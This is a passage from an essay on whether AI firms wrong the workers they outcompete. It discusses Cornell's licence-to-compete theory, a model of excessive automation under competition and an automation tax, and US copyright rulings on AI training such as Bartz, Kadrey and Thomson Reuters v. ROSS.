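If people ordinarily have to answer for harming others, we need to explain why competitors usually don't. Cornell borrows his explanation from the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who discussed a boxing match in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Each boxer should try to win without any concern for the other's success, because a match between two considerate boxers would be pointless. The reasons for holding the match permit this selfishness and also limit it. The gloves, the rules against fouls and the doctor who can stop the fight are part of the same arrangement.

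Markets also have a purpose, which is to give people cheaper and better things, and they achieve it partly because sellers need not worry about each other. Cornell quotes Christopher McMahon, who in 1981 described this as a relaxation of the ordinary moral requirement not to harm people. McMahon added that the relaxation goes only as far as efficiency requires. If a firm could spare someone a loss and the market would work just as well, there is "no economic justification" for causing it. Read strictly, this is a demanding standard for an AI firm. If the firm could give the translator three months' warning without any loss to itself or her clients, the benefits of competition would not excuse failing to warn her.

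Cornell's own account is less strict. People may pursue their own aims within a competition that is valuable overall, so a boxer need not justify each punch by its social benefits, nor a shopkeeper each price cut. But competitors are answerable when their conduct undermines the values that make the competition worth having. Cornell defines a competition wrong as a loss that one party causes another by acting inconsistently with the competition's broader social value.

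Cornell finds the same structure in the old common law of public nuisance. Someone who blocks a public road commits an offense against everyone who uses it. A driver who has to take a detour cannot sue, but a person who suffers a different kind of harm can, such as a rider who falls over the obstruction at night. The rider can sue even though the duty to keep the road clear was not a duty to the rider in particular. Cornell thinks false advertising and abuse of market power work the same way, in that the public sets the rule and the person especially hurt by a breach has the complaint.

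Courts sometimes reason like this openly. In a 1941 case about ice deliveries, Justice Roger Traynor of California wrote that competition justifies persuading a customer to leave a supplier only if the two have no contract, because society gains more from reliable contracts than from the added competition. A union or a health campaign might still be justified in persuading a customer to break a contract.

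The justification can also be hard to judge. In 2010 Apple entered the electronic book market, where Amazon held 90% of sales and sold many titles for $9.99. Apple offered the big publishers contracts that pushed them to confront Amazon together, and average prices then rose by 23.9% in a year. Two appeal judges thought that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy, while the third thought that it had broken a monopoly. Amazon had no right to its position on either account, so for Cornell, whether Apple wronged Amazon depends on what Apple did to the market as a whole. This is a weakness in the view, because if a loser's complaint depends on the effects on a whole market, neither side may know for years whether there was a wrong.

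### A sale that creates nothing

An AI firm can lose its permission to compete in ordinary ways, for example by falsely claiming that humans check its translations. It is harder to say whether an honest firm that uses licensed data could lose it too.

In the version of the translator's story where AI has taken every other job she could do, suppose she keeps her clients by matching the AI's price of 6,000. She does the same translations for them as before, and the AI firm sells nothing. The only change is that her clients gain 54,000 and she loses the same amount, which leaves her much poorer.

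The net gain in the original story came from freeing her for other work. In general, the gain from handing her work to the machine is the value of what she does instead, minus the 4,000 it costs to run the AI. If she has no other work to do, there is no gain, and competition can only redistribute money.

The calculation leaves out three things that could bring the gain back.

The first is her time. If a free year is worth 20,000 to her, she would rather stop than work for 6,000. The clients then gain 54,000 and the firm 2,000, while she loses 60,000 in income but gains 20,000 in time, so the net gain is 16,000. Lichtenberg (2026) reports the economist Alex Tabarrok's argument that people think of unemployment when they hear that AI will reduce work, though it could equally mean a shorter week, more holidays or a longer retirement. It is fair to count her free time in the sum, but she may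 not be able to enjoy it, since a three-day week and a 40% unemployment rate may involve the same amount of work but spread the pay very differently.

Lower prices also bring in new buyers. Suppose a hundred families who could not have afforded the human translator each buy a translation that is worth 200 to them and costs the AI firm 10 to supply. These sales add 19,000 in total benefit, and the price determines only how the families and the firm share it.

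The AI might also be better than she is. If its speed is worth an extra 10,000 a year to the clients, she could not keep them even by working for nothing. The clients would gain 64,000 and the firm 2,000, while she would lose 60,000, for a net gain of 6,000. With all three additions, the licence view gives much less reason to object to the competition, but the justification depends heavily on facts that nobody in the transaction has to check.

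Economists usually set aside losses like hers because they come only through prices. In "When Jack and Jill Make a Deal" (1992), the American philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that effects on third parties are the rule in human dealings, and that both natural-rights theories and welfare economics go badly wrong by treating them as exceptions. A deal between Jack and Jill can change what other people are able to buy or earn even if it never touches their property. Price effects cancel out in a total, which is a good reason to ignore them when measuring efficiency. But because the 54,000 that moves from the translator to her clients produces no net gain, the only thing left to discuss is who gets it, and for her it is the difference between a living and poverty.

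Whether the permission still holds depends on which benefits count. American courts have generally judged competition by what it does for consumers, as Cornell notes, although critics want equality or democracy to count as well. Competition easily meets the consumer standard here, since the clients pay a tenth of the old price, but it has not increased total wealth. A third standard is whether people who lose one competition can expect to benefit from the system over time, through cheaper goods and new work. The consumer standard seems too easy to meet in this case, because any transfer from workers to buyers would count as a success, even where the workers are poorer.

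One pointless sale would not end the licence to compete, because the licence depends on the benefits of competition as a whole. The example matters for the licence view only if many people come to have nothing more valuable to do than run the machine.

### How competition could automate too much

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), Falk and Tsoukalas describe how competition can do damage well before that point. Their model has N identical firms in one industry, each with the same number of tasks. A human does a task for a wage w and an AI does it for a lower cost c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and k sets how quickly this difficulty grows.

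Workers are also customers. They spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. A displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost wage, from a new job or from public support. Each automated task therefore removes this much spending from the industry:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

Because the firms share the industry's sales equally, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N of this loss. Its rivals bear the rest. It goes on automating until the difficulty of the next task uses up the saving less its own small share of the lost spending. A single owner of all the firms would count the whole loss and stop sooner. The shares of tasks they automate are:

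- competing firms: (s − ℓ/N)/k
- a single owner: (s − ℓ)/k
- the difference: ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

Suppose the wage is 100 per task and AI costs 40, so automating a task saves 60. Workers spend half their income in the industry and recover 30% of lost wages, so each automated task reduces spending in the industry by 35. The value of k is 100. The results below are averages over all tasks, automated or not. Before automation, workers' income per task was 100.

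| Number of firms | Lost spending a firm bears per automated task | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 25% | +3.1 | 82.5 |
| 7 | 5 | 55% | −1.4 | 61.5 |
| 35 | 1 | 59% | −2.7 | 58.7 |

With seven firms, both workers and owners end up worse off than if nobody had automated. More competition increases the losses, because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it causes. No firm can avoid the losses by not automating. If one firm refuses while the other six automate 55% of their tasks, it is still hurt by their layoffs and forgoes its own savings, so its profit falls by 16.5 per task instead of the 1.4 it would lose by automating too.

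More capable AI does not help either. If a machine also produces more per task than a human, each firm has another reason to automate, to take sales from the others. Because they all do it, market shares end up where they started.

Falk and Tsoukalas then test possible remedies by asking whether each one changes a firm's decision about the next task. A basic income raises everybody's spending by a fixed amount but does not change that decision. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever the firm earns, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Giving workers shares in their firm helps somewhat, because they spend part of the profits in the industry, but some of that spending goes to rivals. Bargaining with the workforce fails because most of the damage falls on other firms, which take no part in the bargaining. An agreement among all the firms would work if they kept it, but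 each would gain by breaking it.

A tax on each automated task does change the decision. The right rate is the part of the loss that a firm imposes on its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 30 in the seven-firm example. The firm then compares a saving of 60 with a tax of 30 and its own loss of 5, and stops automating at 25%, as a single owner would.

At 25%, the firms pay an average of 7.5 per task in tax, more than the 4.5 they gain by escaping the trap. They are better off only if the government returns the money to them, and then displaced workers get none of it.

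In one version of the paper's abstract, only an automation tax can correct the problem. In the version quoted by Unpopular Front, a political newsletter, such a tax "can" correct it. The milder wording is safer within the model, because the excess automation would disappear without any tax if displaced workers recovered their full wages, and competing firms would automate too little if those workers moved to better-paid jobs.

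### How far to trust the model

Much therefore depends on how well displaced workers do. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that AI will change most jobs but will not bring mass unemployment (Fortune, 2026). If he is right, the trap may be mild, though low unemployment alone would not remove it. The translator whose earnings fell from 60,000 to 35,000 counts as employed, but she has recovered only 58% of her income. Falk and Tsoukalas cite research showing that displaced workers have suffered large, lasting earnings losses in the past.

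What happens to the money that firms save also matters. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht (2026) criticises a different account of AI-driven collapse, given in a widely read essay by Citrini Research, but his objection applies here. He argues that income shifted from workers to owners stays in the economy, because owners spend some of it and save the rest, and their savings pay for investment such as data centres. Prices also fall, so people can buy more.

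Falk and Tsoukalas do allow owners to spend in the industry, which shrinks the excess. In the example above, though, the excess would disappear only if owners spent all their profits there, and few owners of a translation company want that many translations. An owner who buys a boat instead gives work to boatbuilders, whom a model of a single industry leaves out. Falk and Tsoukalas think that adding more industries would make matters worse, since layoffs in each would cut spending in all the others. That is convincing if total spending falls. If spending only moves, boatbuilders gain what the translation firms lose, just as one petrol station gains the takings that another loses.

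The fall in prices raises a further doubt. In the basic model, the industry produces the same amount however much it automates, so when spending drops, the same goods sell for less. Buyers whose income comes from elsewhere gain, but the paper adds up profits and wages in money and so leaves that gain out. The paper acknowledges that its measure understates what people gain in real consumption from more productive AI, and that it does not show that such AI lowers welfare overall.

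The model also has no central bank to keep total spending up. A central bank would ease the problem but might not solve it. Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), economists at the Bank of Canada, find that when AI spreads through one sector, the effect on inflation depends partly on monetary policy, but the labour market unambiguously suffers in the short run.

In the model, firms can compete honestly, each offering a cheaper product, and still destroy some of the benefit that was supposed to justify the competition. This gives the licence view a possible mechanism, but not yet a finding about the real economy.

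### Whether a firm that breaks no rule does wrong

Suppose the trap is real. No law requires the seven firms to stop at 25%, so it is odd to call them wrongdoers for going to 55%.

Cornell thinks people can be wronged even when no rule is broken. He imagines athletes who lose to rivals using more buoyant swimsuits or growth hormones before any rule forbids them, and finds it natural to say that the losers were wronged. This is an advantage of his view, since rules often follow the conduct that shows they are needed. But a firm that refuses to automate may close and lose all its jobs, while a swimmer who races in an ordinary suit only finishes lower. The left-wing newsletter Unpopular Front makes this point with the example of a kindly boss who automates to save some of the staff's jobs.

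Philosophers distinguish a justification, which makes an act right, from an excuse, which makes blame inappropriate. The boss seems to have at least an excuse. Excessive automation may be at odds with the point of competition, but one firm cannot prevent it. The translator would be unreasonable to demand that her employer go out of business for a general benefit that its sacrifice would not produce. She would have a better complaint against firms that lobbied to defeat a workable automation tax, because they would be choosing to keep the trap. Unpopular Front argues that a tax is too timid and that society should coordinate investment itself. In either case, the fault lies mainly in how people set the rules.

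Notice is also a problem, because a firm can look up whether it has broken a law but can hardly work out ℓ for its whole industry. This is a reason not to punish the firm or make it pay for the past. It is a weaker objection to changing the rules for the future, because that does not require anyone to have been at fault.

### Whether a small contributor can wrong anyone

Each firm's share of the damage may be tiny. If the example has a thousand firms, automating one task costs each rival less than 0.04. In HCAMag's *How does the 'AI layoff trap' hurt your business?*, Tsoukalas says every firm feels "a tiny pinch" from a layoff. It would be absurd for a rival to demand an apology for so small a loss.

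Public nuisance law suggests how a worker who loses her job might have a complaint. Her employer's decision contributes only slightly to the public harm, but it costs her most of her income. On Cornell's account, the public harm makes the decision wrongful even though it is small, and her large private loss gives her a personal complaint about it. Similarly, the rider who fell in the road does not have to show that the obstruction seriously inconvenienced the whole town.

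This works only if her loss comes from the wrongful part of the conduct, which would be hard to show using the model. Of every 55 tasks that the seven firms automate, 25 are worth automating even after counting all the lost spending, and the other 30 are the excess. In the model, firms automate the easiest tasks first, so a worker on a difficult task might show that hers was among the 30. In practice nobody could tell which tasks were the excess, and workers on most of the 55 could make some case that theirs were.

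A court could treat each of them as having 30/55 of a complaint, but a tax works better because it reduces the excess without anyone having to identify who was in it. The bowling-alley case supports the same conclusion, since a person cannot recover damages for a loss that beneficial competition would have caused anyway.

### Whether everyone becomes answerable

The most common worry about the licence view is that it applies too broadly. If harm always needs a justification, many innocent acts seem to need one.

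Cornell discusses a shopper who takes the last carton of milk, which Ripstein used as an obvious case of harm without a wrong. Cornell mostly agrees, but he is less sure when the buyer doesn't need the milk, as when someone buys it only to pour it down the drain. He suggests that wasteful consumption may wrong the people who go without. Many readers will find such waste disagreeable but still doubt that the buyer owes the next customer an explanation.

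Cornell also has to say who can complain. If Coca-Cola's label reduced POM's sales, POM's employees might have less money, and their dry cleaner might lose business too. He would limit complaints according to who actually caused the loss and what courts can practically handle. The second limit is sensible but has nothing to do with whether the dry cleaner was wronged, so his theory seems to leave her with a small grievance that courts won't hear.

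Clients are the hard case for this view when the competitor is an AI. Cornell says plainly that nobody wrongs a seller by not buying. If that is so, only competitors need permission, not clients. But in the case where the translator matches the AI's price, the AI firm earned nothing and the clients kept all 54,000. Asking only the firm to justify itself would therefore mean questioning the party that gained least. If clients had to justify themselves too, every customer who accepts a lower price would have to consider how the seller will make a living.

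The licence view works better as a test for rules than as a test for individual purchases. The public can ask whether a market that includes a certain kind of AI still serves the people who depend on it, and can tax or limit that market if it doesn't, while customers go on buying whatever suits them. But this gives up some of what made Cornell's account distinctive, because a translator who loses her clients under bad rules then has a complaint against those who keep the rules in place, and usually none against the firm that sold the cheaper translation.

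## When the competitor was trained on your work

In the translator's story so far, the AI firm has mostly used licensed text. Many real firms have not, and someone whose work helped to build the system that replaced her often makes two complaints in one breath: "you took my work" and "you outsell me". The complaint about taking alleges appropriation, while the complaint about being outsold is the one that the liberty view rejects and the licence view accepts only in special circumstances. Two tests help to separate them:

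- Would the complaint survive if sales had not fallen? If it would, it is about the taking.
- Would the loss survive if the firm had licensed every text? If it would, the taking did not cause it.

If the firm trained its AI on translations that the translator had a right to withhold, she could complain even if all her clients had stayed. Her complaint about the taking therefore does not depend on the 25,000.

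Suppose the firm had asked everyone for permission, paid her 200 a year for a licence and built the same system. Her clients would still leave on the same day, and she would end up with 35,200 instead of 35,000. On these figures, her complaint about the taking is sound but small, and nearly all of her loss comes from competition.

She might not even have received the 200. Translators often sign their copyright over to the client or publisher, who could then have licensed the texts without consulting her. In that case, her work helped build her competitor, but nobody took anything she still owned.

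The tests give a less clear result if licensing would have changed the system. Some authors might have refused to license their texts, the AI might have been worse without those texts, and some clients might have stayed with the translator. Taking the texts without a license would then have caused part of her loss. Much of the argument in American courts is about this possibility.

### Whether training takes anything

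The philosopher Trystan Goetze argued in "AI Art Is Theft" (2024) that AI image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft, and that many other AI applications do too if the argument is right. A case of this kind can rest on the claim people have to decide how others profit from what they make by their own work, without relying on copyright law. Developers use people's work, without asking or paying, as material for a commercial product that is better because the work is good. They therefore take the benefit of labour that other people did for other purposes.

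The usual reply is that theft deprives the owner of something, and the translator still has every page she wrote. She also learned her trade by reading other translators, and she owed them nothing beyond the price of their books. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey applied a version of this reply to copyright in "Fair Learning" (2021). Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but not facts or ideas, so they argued that the law should usually allow an AI system to copy works in order to learn the facts and ideas in them.

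The argument that training doesn't wrong authors because it deprives them of nothing is weaker than it looks. A fare dodger leaves the railway with all its seats, and an employer who withholds a week's wages leaves the worker with all her skills, but both wrong someone. They do so because the railway had set a fare and the employer had promised a wage. Authors have never charged for being learned from, so whether training wrongs them depends on whether they have a claim to control how others learn from their work.

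One can argue that authors have a claim against AI firms that train on their work but not against people who learn from reading it. Stopping a reader from learning from a book would mean controlling what she does with her own mind, while limiting which files a company may copy into a training set would not. The company also makes complete copies of the work, which a reader does not. These differences show that a rule for AI training need not threaten ordinary reading, but they don't show that authors are owed such a rule.

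People more often mention scale. A person who learns from published translations becomes one more translator, with one person's working hours, while an AI system can serve everybody at once. The argument from scale is about being outsold, which matters a great deal to the translator's income. But if learning from a text takes nothing from its author, learning from it to serve a million customers takes nothing either.

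A charge of exploitation avoids the problem of deprivation. The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer analysed exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and thought it could happen even when the exploited person agrees and benefits. The AI firm gains from the work of people who had no chance to bargain, and some of them then lose their living to the resulting system. Even an explicit refusal may have little force. *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026) reports that the publisher Ziff Davis relied on its robots.txt files, which tell automated crawlers what not to copy, when it sued OpenAI under a law against breaking through technical locks. The judge dismissed the claim because such files are "merely requests".

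How much a fair firm would have paid is hard to say. If a system trained on ten million texts earns $10 million a year, an equal share of everything it earns is $1 per text per year. A single author can hardly claim that this is the price of her career. The charge is more convincing when a whole profession makes it, since the firm could do without any one translator's work but perhaps not without the work of all translators.

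### Reaping without sowing

The Supreme Court's 1918 decision in *International News Service v. Associated Press* is the best-known legal source for the idea that nobody may profit from another's labour. The British and French governments had barred the International News Service from their cables during the war. Its staff copied Associated Press reports from bulletin boards and early editions on the East Coast and telegraphed them west, in time to compete with newspapers that had paid for them. Although nobody owned a copyright in the facts, the Court ruled for the Associated Press because, as Justice Mahlon Pitney wrote, its rival was trying "to reap where it has not sown". Cornell used the case to test whether losing competitors have a property right.

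In this case the complaint about taking was hard to separate from the complaint about being outsold, because both agencies sold the copied news. If the International News Service had gathered the news itself, there would have been no loss from copying. The translator's position is different, because a client who needs a contract translated next week cannot use her old translation of a pump manual instead.

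A general rule against reaping what others have sown would also forbid too much. Translators benefit from the work of dictionary makers, and a petrol station benefits when a rival has shown that a junction is busy. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented on similar grounds, writing that knowledge, once voluntarily shared, is normally "free as the air to common use" and that legislatures should make any exceptions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought it enough to make the copier credit its source. American courts have since applied the doctrine narrowly, chiefly to news that is valuable only while it is fresh.

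In "Unfair Disruption" (2020), Lemley and another legal scholar, Mark McKenna, argued that when a new technology disrupts an industry, the established firms often sue for infringement of intellectual property although what really hurts them is the competition. They drew on *Brunswick*, where the bowling alleys' claim failed because they couldn't show that their loss came from what made the defendant's conduct unlawful. If authors had to show the same, the translator could claim for losing control of her texts but not automatically for losing her clients.

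To apply such a rule, a court must know what injury copyright exists to prevent. If copyright exists to stop people selling copies, an AI-written novel that copies nobody's sentences causes no such injury. But if it exists to preserve the incentive to write, large numbers of these novels may be the injury it is meant to prevent. Two federal judges in San Francisco took these opposite views within two days of each other in June 2025.

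### Schoolchildren and a flood of books

Both cases depended on fair use, an exception in American law that lets people copy a copyrighted work without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching and research. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the market for the original. A use is "transformative" if it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original.

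The US Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, describes the earlier ruling. Several authors sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. It had also bought printed books, mostly second-hand, taken them apart and scanned them. The authors did not allege that Claude gave users any infringing text. Judge William Alsup held that training was "quintessentially transformative" and fair use, and compared it to an aspiring writer reading and memorising many books. He also held that it was fair use to scan the purchased books, but not to keep pirated copies in a permanent library, even if Anthropic later used them for training or bought the same titles.

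Alsup refused to count the "explosion of competing works" that AI might produce as market harm. He compared the authors' worry to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well could lead to many more competing books. In his view, copyright law is not concerned with that kind of displacement. His reasoning is close to the liberty view, since a teacher does no wrong to the writers whom the students later outsell.

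In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California called the comparison between training AI and teaching children to write "inapt", because teaching children doesn't give one person the means to generate countless competing books with very little time or creativity. He argued that copyright is meant above all to preserve people's incentive to create, and that AI could destroy this incentive without reproducing any of their work.

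Under this theory, called market dilution, AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works that don't copy theirs. Chhabria expected the effect to vary. He thought readers would still buy Agatha Christie, but AI-written books might keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He also thought news articles, gardening books and typical romance or spy novels were more exposed than memoirs, which people read because of who wrote them.

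The authors in front of him still lost. Thirteen of them, mostly famous novelists, had sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its Llama models. They relied on two other kinds of harm, and Chhabria rejected both:

- They said that Llama could reproduce their text. Neither side's expert got it to produce more than 50 words from any of their books.
- They said that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria thought this was circular, because anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of a fee, and owners would then win every fair use case. He held that authors are not entitled to the market for licensing transformative uses.

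The authors barely mentioned dilution. Meta's expert had found no visible effect on their sales shortly after the release of Llama 3, and they offered no figures in reply. Chhabria noted that they hadn't shown whether Llama could write whole books, or whether those books would compete with these particular works, such as the comedian Sarah Silverman's memoir. He said they also hadn't shown how many sales those books would take, or how much worse off the authors would be than if Meta had been unable to copy their books.

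The last question resembles the test about licensing, though Chhabria compared the actual market with a different alternative, one in which AI developers had not trained on copyrighted books. A model trained only on books that are out of copyright might also flood the market, so only the harm beyond that would count against Meta. He thought this additional harm was probably large, since evidence in the case showed that training on books makes a model better at long and creative writing.

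His ruling bound only the thirteen authors, and he wrote that in most cases unlicensed training would probably be illegal. He did not expect this to stop AI, because a developer that loses on fair use will often just have to pay for a licence. Meta had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, and it expected at least $460 billion in revenue from generative AI over ten years. It found the licences too hard to arrange, partly because individual authors held the rights and no organisation could license them together.

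Chhabria was right that schoolchildren are a poor comparison for the size of the effect. But his own theory has an odd consequence, because dilution is an injury from competition and only people whose work the developer copied without a license can sue over it. If a developer licensed every book and produced the same flood of competing works, the incentive to write would suffer just as much, but authors would have no copyright claim. A novelist whose book came out a month after the training data was gathered would have no claim either.

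That may be less strange than it sounds, because Cornell's comparison with public nuisance would apply here too. If copyright serves the public by keeping people writing, authors who are especially hurt by unlicensed training could have a personal complaint even though they have no right to their readers' business. They would still need to show that the unlicensed part of the conduct caused the harm.

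### What the settlement paid for

Anthropic settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* that the court gave final approval in July 2026 and that Anthropic had to destroy the pirated files. Before the settlement, Judge Alsup had held that the training was fair use, and the only claim heading for trial was about the pirated library. The money was therefore not payment for training Claude, though people sometimes describe it that way.

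The settlement covered roughly 480,000 books that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries and whose copyrights had been registered in time. It paid a little over $3,000 a book before legal fees, usually split between the author and publisher. American law lets the owner of a registered copyright claim between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work without proving lost sales. With so many books, damages for how a company acquired them could ruin it even after it had won the argument about training.

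The settlement entitled authors to the same amount per book whether their sales had doubled or collapsed, so it clearly compensated them for the taking of their books rather than for lost sales. Authors got nothing for a book that Anthropic had bought second-hand and scanned, even if they later lost all their readers to Claude. The settlement also did not give Anthropic a licence for future training or settle claims about what Claude writes.

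The amount was closer to a licence fee than to the income lost when a livelihood goes. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book for a three-year licence to train an AI model. One payment of about that size would replace a small part of the income the invented translator loses in a year.

### A direct competitor that wrote nothing

The first American appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer on 29 September 2026. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the points of law in each judicial opinion. ROSS Intelligence built a rival service that answered plain-language legal questions with relevant passages from about ten million opinions, which nobody owns. The service did not generate text.

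Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, describes how ROSS trained the system. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a question and several passages from judicial opinions, which the contractor graded from "great" to "irrelevant". Its staff used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" answers were most often the passages that Westlaw had linked to the same headnotes. The trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes had plainly been the source of the questions. ROSS advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw, and some law firms switched to ROSS.

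Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She held that Westlaw's headnotes were original enough for protection because the editors' choices showed a minimal "creative spark", as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote. She replied that ROSS had used the headnotes to build a product with the same purpose as Westlaw, so its use was "minimally transformative at best". At the June hearing, ROSS had conceded that the two products are "at some level" the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

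ROSS could have written its questions from the free court opinions. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, quotes the court: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." Because ROSS did not need to take any headnotes, it made no difference that it had taken fewer than one in a thousand of Westlaw's 28 million.

This argument strongly supports a complaint about the taking, but it weakens any claim for the whole competitive loss. If ROSS could have trained its system without the headnotes, it might have won the same law firms a little later and at greater cost. In that case, the copying gave it a head start, and Westlaw would have suffered the rest of the loss anyway. The appeal settled only whether ROSS was liable, not the amount of damages. ROSS had already closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit. A critic who shares Lemley and McKenna's suspicion could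 point out that Westlaw got rid of a competitor years before any appeals court ruled on the copying.

The court also seems to have counted lost licence fees, which Chhabria refused to count. Mills quotes its finding that the market for licensing headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing". The trial judge had thought likewise in 2025. The copyright scholar Matthew Sag, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025), criticised the judge's reasoning but allowed that his finding of market harm might be reasonable, since ROSS had set out to make a substitute for Westlaw. The two approaches may conflict less than they appear to, because Chhabria's rule against counting lost fees applied to transformative uses, and ROSS's use was hardly transformative.

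There are good reasons not to read the decision as a ruling on ChatGPT. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the headnotes were less creative than the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that ROSS competed more directly with the owner of the material it copied. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning soon.

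The editors who wrote the headnotes were not parties to the case. Thomson Reuters owns what its editors write, and it had used the headnotes to train its own AI search function. If it one day replaces those editors with a system trained on their work, they will have no copyright claim. Many salaried translators are in the same position.

### The OpenAI litigation in New York

The largest test so far is *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, which combines suits against OpenAI and Microsoft by newspapers, publishers and authors. The plaintiffs include the New York Times, the Authors Guild and the novelists George R. R. Martin and Jodi Picoult. Judge Sidney Stein has to decide motions for summary judgment, which ask for a ruling without a trial. Kang, whose organisation, Authors Alliance, filed a brief against the dilution theory, counted 56 briefs from outside parties by 20 November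 2026. Of these, 29 supported the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither. At least 44 discussed dilution. The court had not yet approved the authors' request to sue as a class.

The Association of American Publishers warned that publishers could lose revenue and visibility to a flood of AI-generated books "built on the backs of their own works". Unions in the creative industries quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre fiction authors would worry more about being replaced on Amazon as the company's models improved. The prediction is evidence that somebody at OpenAI foresaw the competition, but it does not prove that the competition was wrongful, since a baker who opens opposite another bakery also expects to compete with it.

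The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, put more weight on lost licences. It argued that training is not transformative, that a robust market for training licences already exists, and that knowingly using pirated copies should count heavily against a developer. Its examples of such licences include a deal between the New York Times and Amazon and one between OpenAI and the Associated Press, which won the 1918 case, to license AP stories.

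On the other side, Authors Alliance called dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gave the example of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels. If readers buy non-infringing AI-assisted romances, copyright law gives her no right to keep those books off the market.

*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) supported neither party. Sag argued that training is highly transformative, that licensing at internet scale is impossible, and that licences companies buy to gain access or avoid a lawsuit do not prove that a broader market exists. On dilution, he argued that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative and collective harms.

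Copyright belongs to the owners of individual books, but competition from AI can harm writers as a group. Suppose a thousand people write romance novels, a developer trains on books by six hundred of them, and the resulting AI novels take a fifth of everyone's sales. The six hundred may have a claim, but the other four hundred have none, though they lose just as much. If any one of the six hundred had kept her books out of the training data, everyone's sales would have fallen just as much, so none of them can say that the copying of *her* work caused her loss.

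One answer is that a group can be wronged through many small violations, and that a class action exists to add them up. This deals with the six hundred but not the four hundred. Sag himself left authors some room by accepting that "indirect expressive substitution" may count in appropriate circumstances. That might cover a system that produces convincing imitations of one living novelist.

The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that favours competition, argued instead that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. This fits the licence view well. A firm that doesn't pay for its material can undercut one that does, and it may win because it avoided that expense rather than because its product is better. But the competitor with the best complaint is another AI firm that bought licences, and the translator loses her clients to whichever firm wins.

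### Learning the customer's trade

A 2026 article on Lawfare, an American site about law and national security, raised a version of the problem that does not involve published works, in which AI firms can learn their customers' know-how and then replace those customers. Suppose a small translation agency uses an AI firm's drafting tool for two years. Its staff correct thousands of drafts, upload their glossaries and record which phrases each client dislikes. The AI firm trains on this and then offers the agency's clients the same service directly.

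The licensing test gives a different result when a competitor replaces a business by acquiring its knowledge. General fluency would not have won the firm these clients, who stayed with the agency because of what it knew about them and about pump valves. They might never have left if the firm had not taken the agency's corrections, so the agency's loss depends much more closely on the taking than the invented translator's loss did.

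It is less clear that anybody took anything, because the agency handed over the material itself, perhaps under terms that allowed the firm to use it to improve its products. Copyright protects the wording of a glossary better than the skill behind it, and trade secret law protects only information that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. The law also lets employees use the general skills they learned in a job to compete with their old employer. A defender of the AI firm could ask why learning from a customer should be worse than learning from an employer.

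One reason is that people can agree to one use of what they reveal without agreeing to another. A patient who describes her symptoms to a doctor has not agreed to let the doctor sell her story. If the agency reasonably understood "improve our products" to mean better drafts, the firm abused the agency's trust by using the corrections to take its clients, even if the small print allowed it. If the terms said plainly that the firm might compete, the agency has a weaker complaint, though it may have had little choice but to accept them once all its rivals used the tool. The staff who made the corrections are in an even worse position, because the agency agreed to the terms on their behalf and they may lose their jobs when it loses its clients.

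### The price of a licence or the whole loss

If the AI firm did appropriate the translator's work, how much of her 25,000 loss it should pay depends on what it would have done instead, because compensation restores what someone would have had without the wrong. Suppose that without any unlicensed text, its system would have been good enough for only half of her clients' work. She would then have earned 30,000 from those clients and 17,500 in the other half of her year.

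| What the firm would have done instead | Her income | Loss from the copying |
|---|---|---|
| Left out her translations and used everyone else's | 35,000 | 0 |
| Bought a licence from everyone | 35,200 | 200 |
| Left out all unlicensed texts | 47,500 | 12,500 |
| Built no AI | 60,000 | 25,000 |

The whole loss is compensable only under the last row, which is the hardest to defend. Her right to withhold her translations does not give her a right to stop others from building a translation system without them. The top row is also unattractive, because every translator could be given the same answer, and the firm would then owe none of them anything, even though it could not have done without their combined work.

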